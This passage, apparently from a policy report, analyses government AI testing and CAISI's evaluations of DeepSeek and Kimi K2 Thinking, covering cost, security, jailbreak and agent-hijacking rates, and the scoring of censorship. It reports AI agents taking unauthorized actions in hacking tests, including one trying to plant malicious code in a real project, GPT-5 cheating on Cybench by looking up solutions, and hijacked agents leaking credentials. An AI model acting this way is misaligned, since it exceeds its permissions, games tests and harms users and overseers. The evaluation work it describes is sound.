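It is harder to judge from the accuracy figures how dangerous a model is. If a model gets each step of a six-step procedure right 67% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all six right only about 9% of the time. A trained chemist would catch many of the errors, so the model might help an expert more than a beginner. Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from a model, but a benchmark without novice participants can't measure that directly.

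NIST published its draft guide to evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, about four weeks after DualChem came out. Measuring uplift precisely requires a large trial. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in task with the model's help, and 20 of another 100 complete it without. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the model may have made no difference. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14, but few laboratories can recruit and supervise 2,000 people.

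By the time such a trial ends, the developer may also have replaced the model. The comparison group changes too, because search engines now include answers written by AI. Even a well-run trial can understate the danger if the model refuses to help. To measure the worst case, researchers need a version without safeguards, and for a closed model only the developer can supply one.

### Can a tester without powers have influence?

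The best argument for voluntary testing is how much the companies shared in 2025 and how quickly they acted. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models and internal documents, and its staff were in contact with them daily at critical times. A company that feared a fine or a blocked launch might have dealt with the testers through lawyers and disclosed only what the law required.

But compulsion doesn't always make companies secretive. Bank examiners routinely read confidential loan files that banks must hand over. A law that guaranteed testers minimum access would also leave companies free to offer more.

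Without such a law, a developer can refuse testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, but a person rejected the code before it did any harm. AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests afterwards, but its reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI is unclear.

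The White House may have played a part in the decision about Mythos 5.1. Later in September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted an American review before AISI tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By 11 October it had withdrawn its request that developers not share unreleased models with AISI, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Whoever made the decision, AISI had no right to demand the model. CAISI has no such right either, but the White House could put pressure on developers to cooperate with CAISI.

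Access is also of limited use if nobody acts on the results. Transformer noted that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently mattered much less than the struggle among the president's advisers. Transformer also noted that the companies' system cards for these models list several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by CAISI.

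These facts are weaker evidence for compulsory testing than they first appear. AISI cannot compel testing either, yet by Transformer's account it has more influence than CAISI, along with far more money and staff. CAISI's absence from the system cards could mean that it found nothing, that its findings were secret or that the companies left them out. The Commerce Department had enough power to restrict Mythos and Fable, but the people making that decision paid little attention to CAISI's tests. A legal right to demand models from companies would not have changed that.

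A voluntary system also misses companies that don't join, such as Meta, which was not among the five that had signed by May 2026. Small developers find it harder to volunteer because the terms of the tests are secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government might be deciding which companies got a head start. In late September, six companies signed another voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures may help a company police itself, but they don't replace testing of its models by CAISI.

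The AI Security Institute says this kind of work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers secure their systems. Voluntary access serves the second purpose well because developers also want secure products. OpenAI would lose customers if strangers could take over their sessions, so it had a strong reason to fix the flaws within a day. It would have much less reason to welcome a finding if the only safe response were to postpone a profitable launch while its rivals went ahead. The 2025 work does not show whether a company would delay a launch on CAISI's advice.

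## The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models under the AI Action Plan on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model that January alarmed investors and caused the chip maker Nvidia to suffer the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025).

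The evaluation is now mostly of historical interest. DeepSeek has since released stronger and cheaper models, and some of CAISI's later results support the opposite conclusions. But people still quote the 2025 figures, sometimes inaccurately, and it isn't obvious what each one measures.

### Models and tests

The Chinese models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August 2025. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 also came out in August, so it was not much newer than V3.1.

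Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and censorship. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists many of the public benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and Breakpoint for software engineering, MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge, three recent mathematics contests, and AgentDojo for agent hijacking. CAISI also used private benchmarks that it built with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

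Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' online services. This can only be true of gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models, because GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed. CAISI must have accessed those three through OpenAI and Anthropic.

The DeepSeek results therefore apply to any copy of the weights, whoever runs it. They don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek may use on its own servers, while the results for the closed American models may reflect their developers' filters. This difference hardly matters for programming tests, but it may have widened the gap between the models in the tests of misuse.

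### Software, hacking and science

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. NIST reported the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks".

That phrase could mean 20 percentage points or 20% more tasks, and the scores Ticong reported fit the second reading. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software, the best American model fixed 67% and V3.1 fixed 55%. The gap is 12 percentage points, but the American model fixed 22% more problems. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 74% and V3.1 solved 40%, so GPT-5 solved 85% more.

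SWE-bench has 500 tasks, so its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Cybench has only 40, and the 95% confidence interval for its 34-point gap runs from roughly 14 to 54 points. GPT-5 was almost certainly better at hacking, but the sample is too small to establish by how much.

NIST reports that CAISI examined transcripts from its Cybench tests and found three instances of GPT-5 cheating by looking up a solution online, and none of R1 or R1-0528 doing so. Even if all three counted towards GPT-5's 74%, and it tried each exercise only once, its score without them would have been about 66%, still well above V3.1's.

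The models were much closer in science and mathematics. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, described DeepSeek as nearly at parity in those subjects. He also noted that DeepSeek's newer models far outperformed its older ones. NIST's summary lists neither point among its key findings.

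Comparing DeepSeek with the best American model is also of little use to some buyers. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines can't use GPT-5. The only American model in the evaluation it could have chosen was gpt-oss, and DeepSeek compared well with that. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce December 2025 scores from an index that combines ten evaluations, on which V3.1 in its reasoning mode had 58 points and the larger gpt-oss model had 59. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, V3.1 was about 50 points ahead, which implies that voters would prefer its answer about 57% of the time. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings, but these scores don't suggest that DeepSeek was far behind gpt-oss.

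### Why the cheaper model cost more

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. That model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The finding surprised people who knew DeepSeek for its low prices.

Developers charge for tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Shortly before CAISI's report came out, DeepSeek charged $0.56 per million tokens read and $1.68 per million written, according to VentureBeat. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale vs GPT-5 mini Comparison* (2026) lists GPT-5-mini's prices as $0.25 and $2.00. DeepSeek therefore looked cheaper for tasks with long outputs, such as a long mathematical solution.

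A customer pays for all the tokens a model uses, including those in failed attempts. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 10,000 tokens to read and GPT-5-mini writes 100,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows how V3.1's advantage can disappear.

| Assumption | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1 also writes 100,000 tokens | 17.4 cents per attempt | 20.3 cents per attempt | V3.1, by 14% |
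| V3.1 writes 140,000 tokens | 24.1 cents per attempt | 20.3 cents per attempt | GPT-5-mini, by 16% |
| V3.1 writes 140,000 tokens and solves 50% of problems, while GPT-5-mini solves 65% | 48.2 cents per solved problem | 31.2 cents per solved problem | GPT-5-mini, by 35% |

The token counts and success rates are invented to match CAISI's 35%. In the actual comparison, the two models performed similarly, so success rates can't explain much of the gap. More of it probably came from differences in token use and from DeepSeek's higher price for reading text. Reading is a large expense for agents because they typically reread the record of their work at every step. DeepSeek charged only $0.07 per million tokens for text it had recently processed, so the result also depends on how CAISI treated that discount.

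The finding was out of date almost immediately, because DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp the same week as the report and cut its prices to $0.28 and $0.42. If V3.2-Exp behaved exactly like V3.1 in the last row of the table, a solved problem would cost about 12 cents, well under half of GPT-5-mini's price. When NIST published its evaluation of V4 Pro in 2026, CAISI's own cost comparison favored DeepSeek.

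An article on CryptoRank objected that CAISI had used online access prices, although anyone can install DeepSeek's models locally. For a company that does so, the cost depends on its hardware and how heavily it uses that hardware. The 35% figure does not help such a company, but it was a fair measure for the many customers who paid per token in September 2025.

### Hijacked agents

CAISI had already used AgentDojo, the public hijacking test, on an American model. Researchers at ETH Zurich built the test, which simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging, and banking. Each setting gives the agent mock tools, such as an inbox or a payment system.

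On average, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials.

The number 12 is a ratio of two rates, and readers cannot work out either rate from it. It could mean that one agent obeys 12% of attacks and the other 1%, or that one obeys 60% and the other 5%, which would be far worse for users of the less secure agent. When the lower rate is close to zero, a small change in it also changes the ratio a lot. If the 1% were really 2%, the ratio would fall from 12 to 6.

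Ticong reported actual rates for one kind of attack. R1, an older DeepSeek model, tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for American models. A rate of 37% is alarming for any agent that handles real accounts.

DeepSeek's lower ability can't explain this result, because a less able agent also fails more of the attacker's tasks, which makes it look more secure.

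Resistance to one kind of attack does not guarantee resistance to others. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) reports that attacks on the resources an agent uses succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 and 84.1% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Jailbreaks

CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. It reported that R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American reference models to 8%. For requests that included phishing and malware, Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

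The 12-times figure comes from the hijacking tests, but Meinhardt and colleagues attribute it to jailbreaking. The two results are easy to confuse because 94 divided by 8 is also about 12.

Each rate is a share of requests, and a real attacker can make more than one. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once more than half the time. The rate also covers only a common technique, which developers have good reason to train their models against. Earlier that month, Anthropic had described universal jailbreaks that government testers found in its filters, so a skilled attacker could succeed more than 8% of the time. But R1-0528's 94% rate means that misusing it took hardly any skill.

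R1-0528 was more secure than V3.1, even though V3.1 was newer and more capable. NIST's summary used DeepSeek's strongest model in each category, which was fair to the company but overstates how well any one DeepSeek model performed overall. A customer who chose V3.1 for programming got worse security than the summary's figures suggest.

### Downloads and adoption

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost eleven times their earlier level. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, so the baseline dates from a time when few people outside the field had heard of the company.

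Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that nobody has complete data on the spread of open models, because people can run them on any computer that is powerful enough.

NIST's summary also lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged behind American models. This seems to depend on counting closed models such as GPT-5. Among open-weight models, China led in CAISI's own data. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison.

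CAISI also counted the modified versions of models that people uploaded to Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. A page of its report that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce shows modified versions of Chinese models outnumbering those of American models from February 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek accounted for most of the growth. Modified versions of Alibaba's models outnumbered those of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's models combined. CAISI's evaluation covered DeepSeek but not Alibaba, the Chinese developer whose models people modified most.

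### The weights and the app

Several governments had already blocked or banned DeepSeek's app on government devices before CAISI's report. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among them. The app sends users' questions to DeepSeek, and the data may end up in China, where the government could obtain it. CAISI ran the model weights itself, so its results don't show how DeepSeek handles data.

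In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford accused NIST of deliberately blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own service and running its models elsewhere. Hartford makes open models without the usual refusals and has an obvious stake in the argument. The essay separates three cases: using DeepSeek's service, running the weights on one's own machine, and using a copy on a trusted company's servers. Only the first sends data to DeepSeek. Hartford complained that NIST warned of national security risks while counting downloads, which belong to the case of running the weights on one's own machine.

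The distinction is sound, but it doesn't refute CAISI's main security findings. Jailbreaking and hijacking both exploit the weights, so the weakness is present in every unmodified copy. Hartford invites readers to run a model locally with a network monitor and confirm that it sends no data out. That test works for a chatbot with no tools, but a hijacked agent that can send email can mail its user's passwords to an attacker even when the model runs locally and the attacker has no connection to China.

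Hartford is right that CAISI published no evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights. Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in any advanced AI system. Yet Lutnick warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI" in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes. DeepSeek controls its app and shaped the weights during training, but it can't change or switch off a downloaded copy of the model.

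### Why the safeguards were weak

The weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models could be due to their country of origin, their open weights or the company's own practices. Because DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer in the study, CAISI could not separate the effect of the country from that of the company.

One of the models CAISI tested, gpt-oss, helps to test the effect of open weights because it is American and anyone can download it. Hartford called the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gave no figures. CAISI's average makes this hard to believe for the technique CAISI used. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss can't have responded to more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one. Even that maximum would be about a third of R1-0528's rate.

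*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek's V3.2 and a variant called V3.2-Speciale. Without jailbreaks, V3.2 produced harmful answers in 0.33% of tests and Speciale in 11.67%. With jailbreaks, the rates rose to 9.6% and 45.33%. Since both models came from the same company in the same country, the difference between them must lie in how DeepSeek built and trained them. The test questions differed from CAISI's, so these rates provide little evidence about whether DeepSeek had improved since 2025.

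Other developers' work supports this explanation. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which they say blocks nearly all common threats. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, resisted hijacking better.

Hartford attributed the weakness to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. That is plausible, but how the company spends its money is still a choice. The country may matter indirectly. Meinhardt and colleagues see some evidence that Chinese developers give less attention to safety risks than American ones do, and note that China's content rules shape how they train models. A company can comply with those rules without training its model to refuse requests for malware.

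A business choosing a model in 2025 faced the same weakness whatever its cause, but the cause matters more for policy. If the developer's choices are to blame, a ban on Chinese models would exclude some well-protected models and admit badly protected ones from elsewhere. Buyers would then learn more from a test of each model than from its country of origin.

### "American AI dominates"

Lutnick's statement accompanying the evaluation went well beyond the results. "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said. That reasonably describes the Cybench scores. It exaggerates the gap on SWE-bench, where V3.1 solved about five problems for every six that the best American model solved, and it is wrong for science and mathematics.

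CAISI was more careful than Lutnick in its own report. According to MeriTalk, it described the results as preliminary and said its measurements had known "methodological limitations". It also stated that it was not asserting a model's "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general" by including it. NIST routinely adds disclaimers like this when it names commercial products, so this one was not a veiled criticism of Lutnick, but taken literally it rules out his conclusion.

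Lutnick added that the results showed why relying on "foreign AI" was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign company, so its results were not evidence about Mistral in France, or even about Alibaba. He also treated DeepSeek's lower ability as part of the danger, but a model that fails more hacking exercises is less useful to a criminal, which partly offsets its willingness to help. A DeepSeek model that caught up on Cybench and kept its 94% response rate would be more worrying.

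Burnham saw the improvement in DeepSeek's models as a warning that US export controls on advanced chips were insufficient, and he called for broader controls and stricter enforcement. His interpretation fits the evidence on DeepSeek's progress better than claims of dominance do, although CAISI's scores can't show how fast DeepSeek would have improved without the controls.

### The critics' objections

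Much of the criticism concerned the choice of models. Hartford asked why CAISI had left out other open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, and argued that including them would have shown that weak safeguards are a general problem of open models. This overlooks that the comparison included an American open model, gpt-oss, which Hartford's essay mentions elsewhere. One such model is still weak evidence for a claim about open models in general, and adding Llama and Mistral would have taken CAISI little extra work.

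Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models, such as GPT-3 from 2020. Such a comparison might have shown that DeepSeek was at a stage American developers had already passed, but it would not have helped anyone choosing between the models on sale in 2025.

Tom's Hardware noted that the evaluation omitted V3.2-Exp, whose release might already have made some of the tests irrelevant. No evaluator can include a model released in the week of publication, so the better remedy is to test new models quickly and repeatedly, and to date every claim about who is ahead.

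Hartford made a harsher complaint about the private benchmarks, calling the work "advocacy research" because outsiders can't reproduce the results. Keeping benchmarks private does guard against models memorizing the answers. Outsiders can also partly check the evaluation by downloading the same DeepSeek weights and running the public benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and AgentDojo. The large gaps in programming and hacking appear on public tests, so the main findings do not depend on the private ones. Readers have to trust CAISI on results that come only from private benchmarks, and Lutnick's statement made that harder.

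CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance, and its measurement included the number of tokens. Hartford misread the cost finding when dismissing it as an alleged price per token with no method behind it.

The broadest charge was that the evaluation was industrial policy presented as science. Hartford pointed to the phrase "adversary AI", the commission from the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's praise for American products. The Commerce Department does promote American industry, and Lutnick, its secretary, used the evaluation to do so. But a motive to find flaws doesn't show that the findings were wrong. Meinhardt and colleagues cite independent researchers who also found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to bypass, and Hartford conceded that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than heavily protected American ones.

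NIST's summary is more visibly political than the measurements. Its key findings are all unfavorable to DeepSeek except the one on downloads, which NIST presents as a reason for concern. They include the repetition of Communist Party narratives but omit the near parity in science and mathematics and DeepSeek's rapid improvement, so the summary gives little indication of how quickly Chinese models were catching up.

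## Kimi K2 Thinking and the test for Communist Party positions

CAISI's next published evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI published the results on 12 December as a short web page. A table gives the model's scores for ability, and a chart shows how closely its answers in four languages match Chinese Communist Party positions. CAISI has not published a similar chart since.

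### A modest advance on DeepSeek

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
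| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 83.2 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

"Modest" fits most of these rows. Kimi scored 4.3 points higher than V3.1 on average. The two models tied on Cybench, and Kimi's lead on SWE-bench Verified is seven problems out of 500, which could be chance. The exception is CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit publicly known flaws in web software, and on which Kimi scored 38% higher than V3.1.

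CAISI wrote that the improvement was modest "in particular" in cyber and mathematical reasoning, but the three largest gains in the table are in those two subjects. CAISI may have meant that the progress was concentrated there, though the sentence reads as if the gains there were especially small.

Whether the word fits also depends on the comparison. V3.1 had come out about three months after R1-0528 and beat it by only 2.1 points on average across the same benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking followed after a slightly shorter gap and beat V3.1 by twice as much. An average over eight different tests is crude, but it doesn't suggest that Chinese progress was slowing. CAISI also saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies building models near the frontier.

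Kimi beat GPT-5 only on SMT 2025, and by so little that one or two problems could account for the difference. It was clearly better than Opus 4 at mathematics and clearly worse at hacking and programming. No American model in the table came out after August 2025, so the scores can't show how far Kimi trailed the best American models available when it was released. Among open-weight models, Kimi outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss on every benchmark except Cybench.

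A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Its size partly explains the gap. OpenAI offers a version of gpt-oss that runs on a good laptop, while Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and needs a powerful server. Download counts also exclude people who used the model through an online service, as many probably did.

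### How CAISI scores political answers

CAISI first ran its political test for the DeepSeek evaluation. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the test as 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The model writes its own answers instead of picking them from a list. CAISI attaches "narrative flags" to the questions, apparently to mark the talking points a judge should look for in each answer.

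In its Kimi summary, CAISI doesn't say who chose the questions and talking points, or whether people or another AI model judged the answers. It refers readers to the methods section of its longer DeepSeek report.

Those choices can matter as much as the models do. Two outside projects show common approaches. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model by Naseh and colleagues, used a language model to write 30 questions on each sensitive topic, of the kind "an ordinary user might ask". A language model then labeled each answer as censored or not. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, used Anthropic's Claude to grade every answer from 0 to 3. An AI judge can grade many answers at low cost, but it may reflect its developer's political leanings, so careful researchers also have people grade a sample and report how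 often the human and AI grades match.

CAISI calls its result the CCP alignment score. It is the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that a model's answer agrees with. If question *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* talking points and the answer agrees with *a<sub>i</sub>* of them, the natural reading of that definition for *N* questions is:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*a<sub>i</sub>* / *n<sub>i</sub>*)

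Here is an invented test with three questions.

| Question | Talking points listed | Talking points the answer agrees with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989? | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| What are the camps in Xinjiang? | 5 | 0 (the model refuses to answer) | 0% |
| What is Taiwan's political status? | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The score is the average of the three shares, about 42%. A model could get this score if its answers fully matched the party line on some subjects and not at all on others, or if every answer contained a little of the party line. The score is therefore not the percentage of answers that are propaganda.

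The refusal on Xinjiang lowers the score, although refusing is the most obvious form of censorship. A model that refused every question would score 0%. CAISI labels its chart "higher is more censored", so some of its flags may also cover refusals and omissions, but its published definition mentions only agreement.

### DeepSeek's scores and Kimi's

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives four times as often as the American ones. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1 was therefore only about twice as likely as an American model to repeat the party line in English, but at least four times as likely in Chinese.

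Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were even lower. In Chinese, it was as censored as R1-0528, which CAISI described as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but in English it was less censored than R1-0528.

V3.1's 12% can't be compared with Kimi's 26% because CAISI added questions and narrative flags between the two evaluations, so the difference doesn't show that Chinese models became twice as obedient in three months. For example, a model that scored 12% on the original 190 questions and 40% on 60 added ones would see its overall score rise to almost 19%, even though the model hadn't changed. Kimi and R1-0528 can be compared because CAISI's chart shows both models' scores on the expanded test.

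CAISI's results don't support the claim in an August 2026 Just Security article that CAISI had found agreement with the party "deepening with every new Chinese model", in English as well as Mandarin. Kimi came out five months after R1-0528, but it matched R1-0528's score in Chinese and scored lower in English. Controls had tightened somewhat earlier in 2025. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cited data from the nonprofit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then.

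### Refusals, omissions, falsehoods and opinions

A model can serve the party's interests in several ways. When asked about June 1989, it may decline to answer, or it may describe the students' demands and the return of order without mentioning that soldiers killed people. It may also claim that nobody died, or argue that the crackdown was necessary for China's later growth. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not notice an omission. Anyone can check that the claim about deaths is false. The claim about growth is a judgment that historians can dispute but can't settle by looking up facts.

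Most outside researchers have counted refusals, and their figures vary widely. The political scientist Jennifer Pan of Stanford and a Princeton colleague put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models more than 100 times. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara submitted 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a US House committee found DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses.

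These figures don't contradict one another, because the researchers counted different things. An empty reply is a much narrower category than an "altered" one. The results also depend on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broad range of social topics and found that DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of requests in English, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals fell mostly on subjects such as free speech in China, so the totals alone could mislead a reader about which model is more open.

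Not every refusal is censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that some apparent refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person.

Omissions are harder to count, since the researcher has to know what a full answer would contain. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara got around this by comparing the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers with the answer itself. They found sensitive facts in the reasoning that were missing from the answer, so the model clearly had the information it left out.

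Steering is even subtler. According to UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, when researchers asked Kimi to recommend programs that preserve Uyghur culture, it favored one with ties to Chinese government messaging and played down independent ones. That answer might contain no talking point, and CAISI's method would then not flag it. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) describes hidden leanings of this kind as more dangerous than open refusals. It cites an experiment in which five turns of conversation with a biased model moved undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points.

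The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller for inaccurate answers than for refusals. *Inside the black box* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time in Pan's study, compared with no more than 10% for any American model. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were inaccurate only 8% of the time.

DeepSeek has also departed from the party line altogether. In March 2025, before the stricter R1-0528 came out, the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reported that R1 had described concentration camps and forced labor in Xinjiang and predicted that an invasion of Taiwan would probably fail. These answers fit the low English scores in CAISI's tests better than the idea that DeepSeek simply says what Beijing wants.

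### Questions about other countries

CAISI's questions are about China, while the CEIAS study tested how Chinese models answer questions about other places. In April 2026 its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. Some questions were about food or geography, others about elections, protests or human rights. The author counted an answer as a failure if material about China had replaced much or all of the material about the place in question.

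When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 first discussed Australia, then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The failure rates on the ten most sensitive topics were as follows:

| Model | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

All four companies work under the same Chinese rules, so Qwen's steady 14% shows how much the results depend on the developer. But Qwen was the strictest of the four on Taiwan, where it failed 97.5% of questions. Even when asked about Taiwanese food, it stated that the island is an inalienable part of China. A single average like CAISI's would hide this contrast.

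The study is limited because each model answered each question only once per language, and Claude graded the answers. The author also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore describe what an OpenRouter customer would see and may not hold for models run from downloaded weights.

European intelligence officials have noticed a similar pattern. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* found DeepSeek fairly neutral on Estonia's independence in 1991 but increasingly evasive on recent events. DeepSeek often replied that it was unable to answer when asked about a Chinese ambassador's 2023 statement that former Soviet republics had no effective status under international law.

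### The model, the service and the language

Some censorship is in a model's weights and some is in the software around them. When DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Taiwan in English, it wrote a detailed 662-word answer, then seconds later replaced it with "Let's talk about something else." A filter on DeepSeek's service had evidently removed the model's answer. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek don't cover such filters, so users of the app may encounter more censorship than CAISI measured.

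But Naseh and colleagues found censorship even without the filters, in copies of R1 that they ran themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they also found it carried over to smaller models that developers had trained on R1's output. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by the Psychological Defence Agency for the Swedish government, tested models from ten companies, including some that developers outside China had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the party calls "information guidance".

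By contrast, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 China-related questions differed markedly from those of other models, but that the answers from Amazon's hosted copy of R1 did not. If both copies used the same weights, the way Amazon runs the model must have changed its answers, and buyers can't assume that all copies behave alike.

The service may also explain why two tests found different effects of language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, questioned on about 30 topics, gave almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. CAISI found Kimi far more compliant in Chinese. A filter on a company's servers can block a topic in any language, while a model's own responses depend heavily on the text it was trained on in each language.

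Models do not always give their worst answers in Chinese. UnderReported China describes an audit of answers about the war in Ukraine, in which DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian but sometimes endorsed the Kremlin's talking points in Russian. CAISI's four test languages did not include Russian.

### What Chinese law requires

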